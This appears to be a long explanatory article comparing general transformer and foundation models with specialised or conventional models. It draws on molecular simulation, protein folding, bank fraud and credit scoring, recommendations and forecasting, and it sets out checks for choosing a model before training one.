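ORB v2 has the largest error on heat conduction, but EquiformerV2 does almost as badly with rotational symmetry built in. Both models predict forces directly, which is a more likely cause of the errors than ORB v2's lack of built-in symmetry. Heat conduction depends on how the forces change as atoms move, so predictions of it are worse when the forces don't come from a single smooth energy function. Anyone choosing a model for this use should check how it obtains its forces before checking whether it has rotational symmetry built in.

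Bigi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that unconstrained models trained on large datasets can be more accurate and faster than constrained ones. Their network learns rotational symmetry from data, but it has locality and the irrelevance of atom order built in. It is a graph network that applies a transformer within each atom's neighbourhood, which makes it very different from a plain transformer. It often needs more passes through the data than an equivariant network, but it makes predictions quickly.

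Users can also correct most of the remaining errors afterwards. Averaging the predictions over several orientations makes them nearly symmetric but requires more computation. In a simulation, randomly rotating the molecule before each step keeps small directional errors from building up and adds almost no computation.

### Protein structure

Protein folding is a second test, and one where specialised design famously succeeded. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the task is to predict its three-dimensional shape from their order. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 (2021) builds in several kinds of biological and geometric knowledge. It searches databases for related proteins and lines up their sequences, because positions that change together in evolution are often close in the folded shape. It also keeps a record for every pair of amino acids and updates these records using groups of three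 amino acids, since the distances from A to B and from B to C limit the distance from A to C. The part that produces the final shape is designed so that rotating the structure it is working on rotates its output in the same way.

AlphaFold 3 (2024) dropped the last of these constraints. The network that generates its atom positions isn't equivariant and instead learns rotational symmetry from rotated copies of the training structures. AlphaFold 3 keeps the pair records and the triangle updates, which help it infer distances.

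Apple's *SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) goes much further, removing the search for related proteins, the pair records and the triangle updates, and using only standard transformer layers. The model starts from random atom positions and moves them step by step towards a folded shape, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture. The table gives average TM-scores, which measure how well the predicted overall shape matches the experimental one and equal 1 for a perfect match. CASP14 is the harder of the two benchmarks.

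| Model | CAMEO22 (183 proteins) | CASP14 (70 proteins) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | 0.803 | 0.611 |

SimpleFold reaches 97% of AlphaFold 2's score on CAMEO22, the easier benchmark, but only 85% on CASP14. Part of the gap may arise because AlphaFold 2 receives the sequences of related proteins as input and SimpleFold doesn't. ESMFold is a closer comparison because, like SimpleFold, it replaces the search for related proteins with a language model pretrained on protein sequences, but it keeps a specialised architecture with pair records. SimpleFold scores slightly worse than ESMFold on CAMEO22 and slightly better on CASP14, so the specialised architecture brings no consistent advantage with this kind of input.

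SimpleFold has a clearer advantage on some proteins that change shape. Because it starts from random positions, it can produce several plausible shapes for one protein. So can AlphaFlow, a version of AlphaFold 2 adapted for this purpose. On proteins that change form when bound to a molecule, SimpleFold's predictions of which parts move had a correlation of 0.64 with the truth, against 0.46 for AlphaFlow. On proteins that switch between two different folds, AlphaFlow did better (0.39 against 0.29).

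SimpleFold's training data also depended on the specialised models. Relatively few protein structures have been determined by experiment, and Wang and colleagues could use only about 160,000 of them. The other 8.5 million or so structures used for the largest model were predictions from AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold, so much of what SimpleFold learned about folding came from models with that knowledge built in. In a field with no accurate specialised model to generate such data, a plain transformer would have to learn from experimental results alone, and SimpleFold's scores are weak evidence that it could.

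## Payments and recommendations: learning from long records of events

Experimental protein structures are scarce, but banks and online shops record billions of events as part of their normal business. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Revolut, a banking app, trained on 24 billion events from 26 million customers. The events include payments, trades, taps in the app and messages.

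Customer histories share the properties of text that made pretraining work for language. They are long and plentiful, and their order carries information. A model can also learn from them without labels, by predicting the next event or a hidden one from the rest. Labels such as confirmed fraud are much rarer than events. One payment business in this section had 16 million past events but only 732 known bad payments to train on.

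### Summary features and raw events

Companies usually reduce each event history to a single table row. Analysts choose the columns, such as average spending over 30 days or the number of declined payments this week, and boosted trees make the prediction from them. *EventGPT* (2026), which describes a model for banking histories, points out that somebody must decide which events and time windows to include, and must decide again for every new source of events.

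Suppose two customers each spend $1,500 a month. One spreads it evenly, while the other spends nearly all of it within three days of payday and then has several payments declined. A column for monthly spending has the same value for both. An analyst who suspects that timing matters can add a column for it, which the tree-based model will then use. A transformer that reads the events themselves can learn the pattern without anyone having to think of it first, if enough customers in the data show it.

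*Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the simpler ways to turn events into tokens, used by the Brazilian digital bank Nubank. Each transaction gets one token for the direction of the money, one for the amount (in 21 ranges), and one each for the month, day and weekday, followed by ordinary text tokens for the description. This takes about 14 tokens per transaction, compared with 55 if the whole record is written as text, so a model that reads 2,048 tokens can take in about 146 transactions instead of 37. Nubank's model learns to predict the next token, as a chatbot's does, while Revolut's learns to fill in hidden tokens using the tokens on both sides, as BERT does.

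Chronos and TabPFN are foundation models that a company can download, but Nubank and Revolut each had to pretrain their own on their customers' records. A small lender may not have enough records to do the same.

### A live fraud trial at Ant International

Ant International, a payments company, has run the best-designed comparison with boosted trees so far. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer*, report that from 8 June to 14 October 2026 the company randomly assigned live transactions to one of three systems: the new transformer, periodically refitted XGBoost models, and an earlier neural network that applies attention to tables. The evaluation covered 30% of the platform's transactions.

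For card payments, the trial had two stages. Until 2 August, all three systems scored payments without blocking any, and the researchers later checked how many of the bad payments were among each system's top 0.5% of scores. From 3 August, the scores were used to make real decisions, and each system followed the same rules and could intervene in 0.5% of transactions. The main outcome was the chargeback rate, which is the value of payments that banks reversed, usually after a cardholder's complaint, divided by the value of all successful payments.

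| System | Bad card payments in the top 0.5%, first stage | Card chargeback rate against XGBoost, second stage | Same, adjusted for transaction dates | Chargeback rate against XGBoost, all businesses in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 7.39% | – | – | – |
| Earlier neural network | 16.52% | −12.66% | −12.49% | −13.21% |
| Transformer | 29.79% | −28.28% | −26.09% | −37.74% |

If XGBoost allowed $1,000 of card chargebacks per $1 million of sales, the transformer would allow about $720 to $740. This reduction is consistent with the first stage, in which XGBoost's top scores missed 92.6% of the bad payments and the transformer's missed 70.2%. The 24% drop in missed payments explains why finding four times as many bad payments cut chargebacks by only about a quarter.

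Han and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these results. They also stopped counting chargebacks on 25 October, 11 days after the last transactions, and cardholders often take longer than that to dispute a charge. The early cut-off affects all three systems, so it would distort the comparison only if the frauds they missed tend to be reported at different speeds. The card result is safer to quote than the 37.74% figure because Han and colleagues explain its dates and calculation more fully.

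Another uncertainty is whether fraudsters will adapt differently once the transformer makes every decision. Fraudsters retry after rejections. In one example from the paper, a fraudster changed card and then device after two rejections and got through on the third attempt, two minutes after the first. Because the company assigned transactions rather than people to the three systems, such a fraudster could face a different system each time. The comparison was still fair, because all three systems faced the same mix of attempts.

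The trial compared whole systems, so it doesn't show that attention beats decision trees when both have the same information. The new model combines the payment histories of the user, card and device with a table of conventional summary features and a graph of links between users. In a separate offline test, the full model caught 10.1% of bad payments within the 0.5% budget. It caught 1.8% without the histories, 4.4% without the summary features and 5.5% without the graph, so the histories contributed most. Ant could have given XGBoost the transformer's numerical summary of each history as extra columns, but the trial didn't include that option.

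Pretraining helped most where labels were scarce. On two groups of merchants, the pretrained model did better with a quarter of the labels than the same architecture trained from scratch with all of them. For the Hong Kong business with 732 known bad payments, the pretrained model caught 27.8% within the budget using a tenth of the labels, while the version trained from scratch caught 10.4% using all of them.

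### Credit decisions at Nubank

Nubank tested its new credit model, nuFormer, on past data and then fully deployed it. The task was to predict whether a customer would be 65 days late on a payment six months later. The existing model was LightGBM with 291 features, including credit bureau scores. nuFormer joins the transformer to a second neural network that processes those features, and Nubank trained both together on 203 million rows. In a later test period, nuFormer's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random reliable customer) was 1.25% higher than LightGBM's in relative terms. If LightGBM ranked 80% of such pairs correctly, nuFormer would rank 81% correctly.

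Braithwaite and colleagues say this gain is three times that of a typical successful model update at the bank. It also held steady over six months of data after the training period. Nubank now uses the model for all its customers in one market, more than 100 million people. Because defaults take months to appear, the bank did not run a live test of every variant. It reports a 32% rise in an internal proxy for long-term results, but doesn't identify the measure. The deployment shows that the bank trusts the model, but that is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison.

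nuFormer adds to the hand-built features more than it replaces them. On a subset of 10 million rows, the features alone gave an AUC 0.96% below that of the combined model, while the transformer alone was 2.83% below it. A bank that had simply swapped its table for a transformer would have ended up with worse predictions. The combination did make some of the analysts' work unnecessary, since Nubank could drop 90% of the features that duplicated what the transformer had learned from transactions.

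The bank could also have kept its boosted trees. When the researchers gave LightGBM the transformer's output alongside the 291 features, AUC rose by 0.97%, more than three-quarters of the full gain. For a company with a working LightGBM system, adding this input is a much smaller change than replacing the system.

General language models brought no advantage. Braithwaite and colleagues replaced Nubank's transformer with two versions of Qwen3, an open language model, and wrote the transactions out as text. Both versions did slightly worse than Nubank's model and took 3.7 and 9 times as long to train. They did worse partly because only 24 transactions fitted into the input instead of 81. Nubank's model did about as well as Qwen3 when limited to a similar number, so Qwen3's knowledge from the web didn't seem to help predict defaults.

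Training on transaction records also carries a risk that training on ordinary text does not, because banks later change the records. A payment can go from pending to approved to reversed, and its description and date can change too. Nubank found that early repayments of "buy now, pay later" purchases altered the dates of past transactions, which leaked information about the future into the training data. It now reconstructs each history as it stood on the day of the prediction.

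### Offline results from Revolut and Visa

Ostroukhov and colleagues tested PRAGMA only on past data and reported only relative changes against Revolut's existing models, about which they disclose little. They pretrained PRAGMA in three sizes, then adapted each to six tasks by adjusting 2 to 4% of the weights. The table shows the relative changes for five of those tasks.

| Task and measure | 10 million parameters | 100 million | 1 billion |
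|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default, area under the precision–recall curve | +70.3% | +98.0% | +130.2% |
| Loan default, AUC | +6.2% | +10.1% | +12.4% |
| Fraud, share caught | +33.4% | +66.4% | +64.7% |
| Product recommendations, average precision | +10.6% | +31.5% | +40.5% |
| Whether a customer will be profitable, AUC | −0.8% | +0.9% | +2.6% |
| Whether a payment will recur next month, F1 | +5.2% | +5.8% | +5.6% |

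PRAGMA's 130.2% gain in area under the precision–recall curve is so large partly because that area can be very low when few customers default. A rise from 0.05 to 0.115, for example, would be a 130% gain. PRAGMA's 12.4% gain in AUC is still ten times Nubank's. But a relative gain also depends on how good the old model was, so the larger gain doesn't show that PRAGMA is the better model.

Much of the improvement on loan defaults seems to come from reading raw events rather than from pretraining. The pretrained medium-sized model's area under the precision–recall curve was 98.0% higher than the incumbent's and 13.0% higher than that of the same architecture trained from scratch. This implies that the model trained from scratch was about 75% above the incumbent. A company with as many labelled loans as Revolut may therefore get most of the benefit by training from scratch, as in claim (a).

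A model a hundred times larger was barely better on recurring payments. A subscription usually goes to the same merchant for a similar amount each month, so a small model may capture nearly all of the pattern. Pretraining added only 0.6% on this task, and a separate language model for payment descriptions added 0.1%. *CADENCE* (Wu and Huang, 2026) instead describes a transformer with only 2.7 million parameters, built for Slope, a lender to small businesses, to predict the day when a particular customer or supplier will next pay or charge the business. It was trained on 47 million transactions in about 30 hours of GPU time and uses existing language models to represent the meaning of each transaction.

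CADENCE replaced a formula that looks for a fixed number of days between payments. The formula is imprecise for monthly schedules because months differ in length. The share of payments that CADENCE timed to within a day was 93.3% higher, in relative terms, than the formula's. Slope then used CADENCE's outputs in the existing credit models in place of the formula's. In an evaluation on real applications, the lender could approve 18.2% more applications at the same loss rate. The comparison with the formula shows that a company without billions of events can use a small transformer to improve the inputs to its existing model. It doesn't show whether CADENCE is better than PRAGMA, because Wu and Huang didn't test PRAGMA on the same data.

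PRAGMA scored 47.1% lower than Revolut's existing model at detecting money laundering. Launderers move money through chains of accounts, and the existing model uses links between customers, while PRAGMA reads each customer's history separately. The result may somewhat exaggerate the gap, because the researchers used PRAGMA's frozen output for this task instead of adapting the model. Ant used a graph of links between users to address the same weakness.

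Visa's results are the hardest to interpret. In *TREASURE*, Yeh, Saini and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on about six billion card transactions and tested it on the last month of data. It scored 111% higher than the deployed system at detecting abnormal behaviour, on an internal measure that Visa keeps secret. Visa had not yet put the model into full production when the paper appeared.

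The comparisons within Visa's experiment are more useful. The same architecture trained only to detect abnormal behaviour already improved on the deployed system by 96%, so learning several tasks together contributed a small part of the gain. When Yeh and colleagues replaced the transformer with each of two kinds of recurrent network, the improvement fell to 44% and 40%. In forecasting, the recurrent TiRex models perform about as well as transformers, but attention made a large difference on Visa's card histories.

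### Live tests of recommendations

Recommendation research has a history of weak comparisons. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach examined 18 neural recommendation methods from leading conferences and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Well-tuned simple methods, such as suggesting what similar users liked, often beat six of the seven. The seventh didn't consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. The study predates today's production transformers, so it isn't evidence against them, but it is a good reason to give more weight to live tests against systems that a company depends on.

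LinkedIn has run three such tests of its transformer, TransX, but only one compares it with an older kind of model. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe the older model in *TransX Technical Report* as a specialised network that ordered recommendations in emails and notifications, using hand-built features to summarise each user's history. TransX raised conversions, the actions that recommendations are meant to lead to, by 1.33% relative to the older model. LinkedIn assigned users at random, gave each model about 20% of the eligible traffic and ran its tests for at least a week. A difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 such tests if the models were equally good.

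The gain was 1.47% for users with long histories and 1.12% for those with short ones, so it didn't depend on unusually active users. TransX had larger gains in another test, 6.02% in clicks and 4.45% in conversions, but it was compared with a model that already used attention over users' histories. That test measured the benefit of improving a sequence model, so a company that still uses summary features can't assume it would see the same improvement from switching. LinkedIn still runs a model of the older type for requests that have no stored summary of the user's history.

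Tencent's OneRanker replaces only part of the process that selects advertisements on WeChat's video platform. Originally, one stage picked candidates from tens of millions, a second narrowed them down, and a third put the remaining ones in their final order. In *OneRanker*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) merged the first two stages into one model that passes 500 ranked candidates to the third, which they left unchanged. The old first stage was already a generative sequence model, so the test mainly measures the benefit of merging the two stages.

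The main outcome was sales from advertisements that Tencent optimises for clicks or purchases, which make up most of the total. The table gives the changes with 95% confidence intervals.

| Share of traffic | Sales from these advertisements | Total sales | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +1.34% (0.16 to 2.52) | +0.41% (−0.83 to 1.65) | +0.72% (0.46 to 0.97) |
| 20% | +0.64% (0.21 to 1.08) | +0.78% (0.28 to 1.27) | +1.15% (1.00 to 1.30) |
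| 80% | +0.35% (0.02 to 0.68) | +0.08% (−0.45 to 0.62) | +0.45% (0.33 to 0.57) |

The 1.34% in the paper's abstract is the least precise estimate. Its interval contains both later results, so chance could explain part of the decline. Sun and colleagues attribute the decline to the change in traffic coverage. After the full rollout, they returned 5% of traffic to the old system and measured a 2% advantage for OneRanker, but they give no interval for that result.

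Total sales rose significantly in only one of the three phases. Costs, which here seem to mean advertisers' spending, rose more than total sales in every phase, though the sales figures are too imprecise to be sure of the difference. Sun and colleagues argue that the extra spending bought better engagement, because click and purchase rates also improved. These results don't establish whether each yuan spent on advertising now produces more sales.

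### How much of the standard transformer is left

AliExpress, Alibaba's international shopping site, uses a transformer to rank products for all its users. In live tests, it raised orders by 7.47% and the value of sales by 8.65%, according to Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SORT*. It is far from a language model with products in place of words. A language model has at most some hundreds of thousands of tokens and gets a training signal at every position. AliExpress has to handle product catalogues on the scale of billions, and its ranking model learns only from the products on offer, most of which the customer ignores. The engineers therefore made many changes, including these:

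- They first trained the vectors that represent products by predicting the next item in customers' histories, which supplies many more training signals than purchases do.
- They left out customer identification numbers, because a separate vector for every customer encourages overfitting.
- They stopped candidate products from attending to one another, so that each product's score depends only on the customer and the product itself.
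- They limited attention in most of the history to nearby items.
- They dropped older items layer by layer, until at most 128 tokens besides the candidates remained.
- They replaced the part that processes each token separately with many smaller networks, only a few of which run for any one token.

Dropping older items makes the design specific to shopping, unlike changes such as the smaller networks and the limits on attention, which are also common in language models. It nearly halved the computation and improved accuracy, which the engineers attribute to old behaviour becoming less relevant. Exponential smoothing is based on the same assumption about old sales figures. The model that replaced specialised networks therefore improved when its designers added some specialist knowledge back.

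The payment models contain similar design choices. PRAGMA encodes each event separately before comparing events, and has daily and weekly cycles built in. Ant's system includes a graph network. Experts working on these models spend less time designing input features and more time deciding what a token is, which tokens may attend to each other and what the model should predict in pretraining. A company that adopts a transformer will probably still have to pay for expertise.

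These models are general across questions about the same kind of record. Nubank applied one architecture and training procedure to five prediction problems in two countries, pretraining again on local data for the second country. The new model improved on the existing one every time, by 1.25% to 7.54% on the respective measures. LinkedIn adapted a single pretrained model both to find candidates and to rank them. None of the companies has shown that its model also works on molecules or monthly sales, and the changes that make SORT good at ranking products would be of little use there.

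## Screening a new problem before training anything

Few problems match a published comparison exactly. A water utility that wants to predict burst pipes may have a table of pipes, years of pressure readings and a map, and no benchmark covers that combination. Before paying for a trial, the utility can measure some properties of its data and task, then check which models tend to do well on problems with those properties.

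Computer scientists call this the algorithm selection problem. Rice (1975), in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, which appeared as a journal article in 1976, described it with a set of problems, a set of algorithms, a score for each algorithm on each problem, and some features that anyone can measure without solving the problem. The aim is to find a rule S that turns the features f(x) of a problem x into a good choice of algorithm:

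x → f(x) → S(f(x))

A rule that chooses an algorithm from a problem's features saves money if measuring the features costs less than trying the algorithms, and if the features are related to which algorithm works best. Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues note in *Automated algorithm selection* (2019) that for practically every well-studied computational problem, different algorithms work best on different instances, so a good rule could improve on using one algorithm for every instance. The checks below measure features that might help in choosing between a sequence model and a task-specific one.

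### Limits on speed, explanation and licence

Limits on cost, latency (the time per prediction) and data privacy are the easiest to check, and failing one can rule out a model immediately. MIT Sloan Management Review lists all three among the reasons a language model may be unusable even on a task that suits it. A card payment needs an answer in a fraction of a second, while a monthly sales forecast can run overnight, so a company should write down the longest acceptable delay at its busiest hour, including the time to fetch a customer's history.

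The company should also find out whether it must explain its decisions to anyone. A strict requirement favours a linear formula or a single small tree. It favours boosted trees less than people often assume, because nobody can read hundreds of trees, although good tools exist for explaining their predictions.

Licences can be just as restrictive. Those for the released weights of TimesFM-3 and TabPFN-3.5 don't allow commercial production use. If one of these limits rules out a model, the company may still be able to pay for a commercial licence, use a smaller model, or compute a summary of each customer's history in advance.

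### Whether order carries information

A model that reads events in order has an advantage only if the order contains information. *Does It Look Sequential?* (2024) proposes shuffling each user's events and measuring how much of the sequential pattern disappears. The simpler version of the test needs no trained model, because it only counts how often one kind of event follows another. Suppose a card change comes straight after a declined payment 4,000 times in a bank's records, but only 900 times once the events are shuffled. The original order is then clearly not random. The other version takes more compute, because it involves training a sequence model and measuring how much its accuracy falls after shuffling.

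The bank still has to check whether the order of events is related to fraud. It can compare the fraud rate after "declined payment, then card change" with the rate after the same two events in reverse. If the rates are equal, a table that only counts the two events may be enough.

The company may also have created the order itself. *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens* (2023) reports that shuffling a popular dataset of film ratings sharply reduced the accuracy of sequence models. But the website's recommendation engine had largely determined the order in which users rated films, so a model could score well by imitating the engine. A bank should be equally suspicious of the order of events that its app prompts.

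A strong link between the order of events and the outcome favours a model that reads raw events. The lack of a link counts against such a model but not against TabPFN, which doesn't need its columns or rows in any particular order. For forecasts, the company should also check whether outside information, such as the weather or planned promotions, adds anything to the series' own history.

### How much data there is, and where it comes from

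A team should count labelled cases and unlabelled records separately. Pretraining on the company's own data suits problems with many records but few labels, as at Ant International. If both are scarce, a downloadable foundation model is the natural candidate. With more than 100,000 labelled rows, tuned trees and conventional networks become competitive again. The number of groups also matters, because a table with 500,000 patients from 12 hospitals contains only 12 examples of how hospitals differ.

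For forecasting problems, the better type of model can depend on how much history the models see. In *QuitoBench*, Xue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared pretrained forecasters with small networks trained from scratch on traffic records from Alipay, a payment platform. When the models could see only the last 96 time steps, the small networks' average error was 25% lower. With 1,024 steps, the pretrained models' error was 18% lower.

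The small networks had already learned from thousands of earlier time steps of the same services, so this result is not a reason to train a network from scratch when histories are short. In the series recorded every ten minutes, 96 steps cover only 16 hours. A pretrained model's input therefore didn't include a full daily cycle, whereas the small networks could have learned that cycle in training. A shop with two years of monthly sales for one product has no such extra data. If its sales are seasonal, using a pretrained model or repeating last year's figures is the safer choice.

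Xue and colleagues also varied the amount of training data from 10,000 to 100 million values. Over that range, error fell by 66% for CrossFormer, a transformer with about a million parameters, and by 24% for the much larger TimesFM-2.5, trained on the same data. A company with plenty of its own data may therefore do better with a small transformer trained for the task (claim (a)) than with a foundation model.

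Whether a tabular foundation model was trained on data from a buyer's industry may matter less than buyers expect. Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, trained 88 transformers, each on a single real table, and tested them on 107 other datasets. The models did no better on tables from the same subject area as their training table than on other tables. One model trained only on the pixel values of handwritten digits could predict house prices in California.

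The number of different prediction tasks in training mattered much more than subject matter. Each task uses one column as the target and some of the others as inputs, so a table with many columns supplies many tasks. The experiments were small, and subject matter may be more important in other settings. Still, a buyer of a tabular model should probably check whether their data resembles the training data in form before checking whether it resembles it in subject. Kumo Tabular, for example, ranked lower on tables that were larger than its training tables or divided into groups.

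### Known laws and new conditions

The next step is to list any rules that the outcome must obey exactly. An exact rule favours a model with that rule built in, especially when data are scarce or when small violations build up, as they do in a molecular simulation. A rule of thumb such as "recent months matter more" deserves less weight because it may be wrong for a particular series.

How hard the rule is to learn from examples also matters. A large dataset can roughly cover the rotations of a molecule, for example, but not the possible orders of its atoms. Many business rules can stay outside the model. If a bill equals consumption times a tariff, the company can predict consumption and then multiply it by the tariff.

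The company should then compare its past cases with the ones the model will face, estimating what share of next year's predictions will concern hospitals, shops or machines that are absent from the data. A high share favours tuned conventional models, as it did on BeyondArena, unless the foundation model can make good use of the group column. Later dates alone mattered little on average on BeyondArena, but a company whose customers or prices change quickly should be more careful than that result suggests.

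### How much of the outcome anyone could predict

A new model can't help much when the outcome depends mostly on chance. In a table, cases with identical records show the limit on accuracy. If 30% of the customers with a certain record leave, no model using that record alone can be right about more than 70% of them. When the current model is already close to this limit, a replacement that uses the same columns can barely improve on it. New inputs can raise the limit, because raw events may distinguish customers who look identical in the table.

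For a time series, a common measure is spectral predictability, written Ω. It treats the series as a sum of waves and measures how far the series' power is concentrated in a few frequencies:

Ω = 1 − H / log K, where H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here K is the number of frequencies and pₖ is the share of power at frequency k. A pure sine wave has an Ω of 1, and noise with equal power at every frequency has an Ω of 0. If one of 100 frequencies has 90% of the power and the other 99 share the rest equally, Ω is about 0.83. A laptop can calculate Ω in seconds.

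*Spectral Predictability as a Fast Reliability Indicator for Time Series Forecasting* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares Ω with the published results of 51 models on 28 datasets. Error generally fell as Ω rose. When Ω was above 0.5, zero-shot models had errors 20 to 60% lower than those of statistical formulas and task-trained networks, but they had no clear advantage when Ω was below 0.4. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend concentrating on zero-shot models when Ω is high and on models that need less compute when it is low.

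The Alipay results contradict this advice, although Xue and colleagues used nearly the same measure. CrossFormer's average error was 24% lower than that of Chronos-2, the best pretrained model in the test, on the more predictable series, but only 3% lower on the less predictable ones. CrossFormer probably had a larger advantage on predictable series because it could learn the platform's regular patterns directly from plenty of training data. Predictable series were easier to forecast in both studies, but the kind of model that benefited more was different.

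Ω also has practical limits. Wang and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 time steps, or 83 years of monthly data. The series must also be stable and not depend mainly on outside shocks. Even then the rule can fail. On one dataset with an Ω of 0.66, statistical formulas beat zero-shot models by nearly 50%. A high score may also just mean that the problem is too easy to need a transformer. *Time Series Forecastability Measures* (2025) notes that a constant series gets the highest score.

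*Model-agnostic predictability quantification of multivariable time series* (Shu and Lampos, 2026) describes a newer measure that takes outside variables into account. The method cuts the data into windows, each with a past and a future. For every window, it finds the windows with the most similar pasts (nine if there are 1,000 windows) and checks whether their futures move in similar directions. The score is near 1 if similar pasts lead to similar futures and near 0 if they don't.

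On artificial series with known predictability, the score correlated with the true value at 0.96. On real data, its correlation with a forecasting model's performance was 0.96 for weather and 0.83 for flu. A company can calculate the score with and without its promotions calendar to estimate whether the calendar helps. The score estimates how hard the task is, but it doesn't indicate which model to choose.

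### How well dataset properties pick the winner

Several studies from 2026 tested whether a problem's measurable properties can predict the best model for it. In *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) used the results from TabArena's 51 tables. They measured 277 properties of each table, such as its size, its missing values and the correlations between its columns. For each table, they learned a rule from the other 50 and used it to predict which side of the comparison would win. The baseline was to always pick the side that wins more often.

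| Comparison | Correct when always picking the usual winner | Correct using all 277 properties |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation models or other models | 78% | 76% |
| Conventional networks or trees | 55% | 47% |
| TabICLv2 or TabPFN-2.6 | 51% | 45% |

The properties made the predictions slightly worse in all three comparisons. Using just five basic properties, including the numbers of rows and columns, raised the first figure to 80%, but that is only one more table out of 51. With so many properties and so few tables, a rule can easily fit coincidences.

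The one partial success was for the two foundation models in the last row, where a single property, how well the columns predict one another, raised accuracy from 51% to 76%. TabICLv2 did relatively better on tables with more redundant columns. Herre and colleagues supported this by adding irrelevant columns to a table. TabICLv2's performance fell more than TabPFN-2.6's, but most of the difference disappeared when the added columns were near-copies of one another. The 76% is probably too high, because the researchers had selected the property using all 51 tables, including the ones they later left out.

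More datasets might reveal patterns that 51 tables can't. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTabBench*, collected 3,030 tables and compared boosted trees, conventional networks and an early version of TabPFN on the 1,815 that TabPFN could handle. TabPFN won on 34.5% of them, networks on 33.9% and trees on 31.6%. The tables that each kind of model won had different properties on average:

| Winner | Average number of rows | Share of columns that are categories | Average skewness of the columns |
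|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 6,144 | 44% | 0.80 |
| Conventional networks | 8,260 | 57% | 0.65 |
| TabPFN | 2,773 | 37% | 0.63 |

Skewness measures how lopsided a column's values are. Incomes, for example, are skewed when a few people earn far more than the rest. With so many tables, even modest differences in averages are statistically significant, but the groups may overlap too much for those differences to be good predictors for a single table. Jiang and colleagues didn't test predictions on new datasets. They also ran every model without tuning, and included several tree models and several networks but only one version of TabPFN, so the near-tie is weak evidence about the current models.

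Forecasting results are similar. Xue and colleagues sorted the Alipay series into eight groups by whether trend, seasonality and forecastability were high or low. They write that foundation models won six groups, but their figures for the best model of each kind show Chronos-2 ahead in only four. Chronos-2 won all four highly seasonal groups and CrossFormer won the other four, so seasonality alone separates the winners. But Chronos-2's error was at most 2% lower in the groups it won, while CrossFormer's was up to 48% lower in the others. A company could therefore have used CrossFormer for every series with almost no loss of accuracy.

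Zhang and colleagues tested whether the structure of a series helps to choose a shortlist of three models. On datasets left out of the selection, a shortlist from the overall leaderboard included the best model in 138 of 211 cases (65%). Shortlists based on the relevant feature, such as trend or intermittency, included it in 140 or 145 cases, depending on the measure. For intermittent series, the leaderboard shortlist included the best model in 7 of 15 cases, and the feature-based shortlists included it in 8 and 6.

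A dataset's properties predict how difficult a problem is better than they predict which model will do best. *TabReliBench* (2026) found that they predict the average score across models much better than the differences between models. This makes sense because noise or a shortage of data hurts every model, while the winner may depend on details that no summary captures. The broad rankings also miss some conditions that matter. For example, TabArena contains no grouped splits, so Herre and colleagues couldn't have detected the effect of applying a model to new hospitals.

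A sensible screen therefore starts with the model that usually wins in the field and departs from it only for a strong reason, such as a failed limit, an exact law or new groups. This gives a rough prior probability that the new model will win, but it can't replace a test on the company's own data. Wang and colleagues likewise present Ω as a first filter to apply before validating the remaining models.

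### Two invented cases

Suppose a payment company uses XGBoost with 200 summary columns to detect fraud, and a manufacturer wants to forecast orders for a pump seal that sells about three times a year. Their answers might look like this:

| Check | Payment fraud | Pump seal |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Answer within 100 milliseconds; reasons for refusals | Forecast can run overnight |
| Order | Fraud is five times as common after "declined payment, then new card" as after the reverse | No pattern in the gaps between orders |
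| Own data | 20 billion events, 60,000 confirmed frauds | 30 orders in ten years, one unit each |
| Pretraining on similar data | The company could pretrain on its own events | Public models have seen many monthly series |
| Exact laws | None | None |
| New conditions | Later months, new customers, fraudsters who adapt | Later months |
| Predictability | Raw events distinguish payments that look identical in the table | Little beyond the average rate |

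The fraud case is favourable mainly because the order of events matters and the current table omits much of that order. The company also has far more events than labels, which is when pretraining helps most. A reasonable prior might be a 75% chance that a transformer reading raw events alongside the existing columns would catch more fraud than XGBoost does now. It shouldn't be much higher, because companies are more likely to publish successes than failures, which probably makes the published results look too good.

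Some answers could still change this judgement. If the model can't respond within 100 milliseconds, the company may have to process each customer's history in advance, which would miss the latest events. If the fraud runs through networks of accounts, a model that reads each customer separately may fail, as Revolut's did on money laundering. If the company must give reasons for refusals, it may prefer to keep XGBoost and add the transformer's output as an extra input.

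For the pump seal, the manufacturer mainly needs to know how many to keep in stock. If a new delivery takes four months, the manufacturer can expect one order while it waits. Assuming that orders arrive independently at a constant average rate, the chance of more than three is about 2%, so a stock of three would usually be enough. But thirty orders don't determine the rate precisely. It could plausibly be anywhere from 2.0 to 4.3 a year, which puts the chance of more than three orders between 0.5% and 6%. A larger model can't remove that uncertainty if the order history has no further pattern.

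Simple methods are also competitive here. Croston's method, a standard choice for such parts, treats whether an order comes and how large it is separately, as *fable.intermittent* (2026) explains. The same source describes fixed distributions, which treat every month as an independent draw, as a solid benchmark. In the simulation by Ebrahim and colleagues, the part sold in 30% of months, close to the rate for this seal. A method designed for intermittent demand gave slightly better quantiles than TimesFM-3, nearly always by estimating one fixed probability of a sale.

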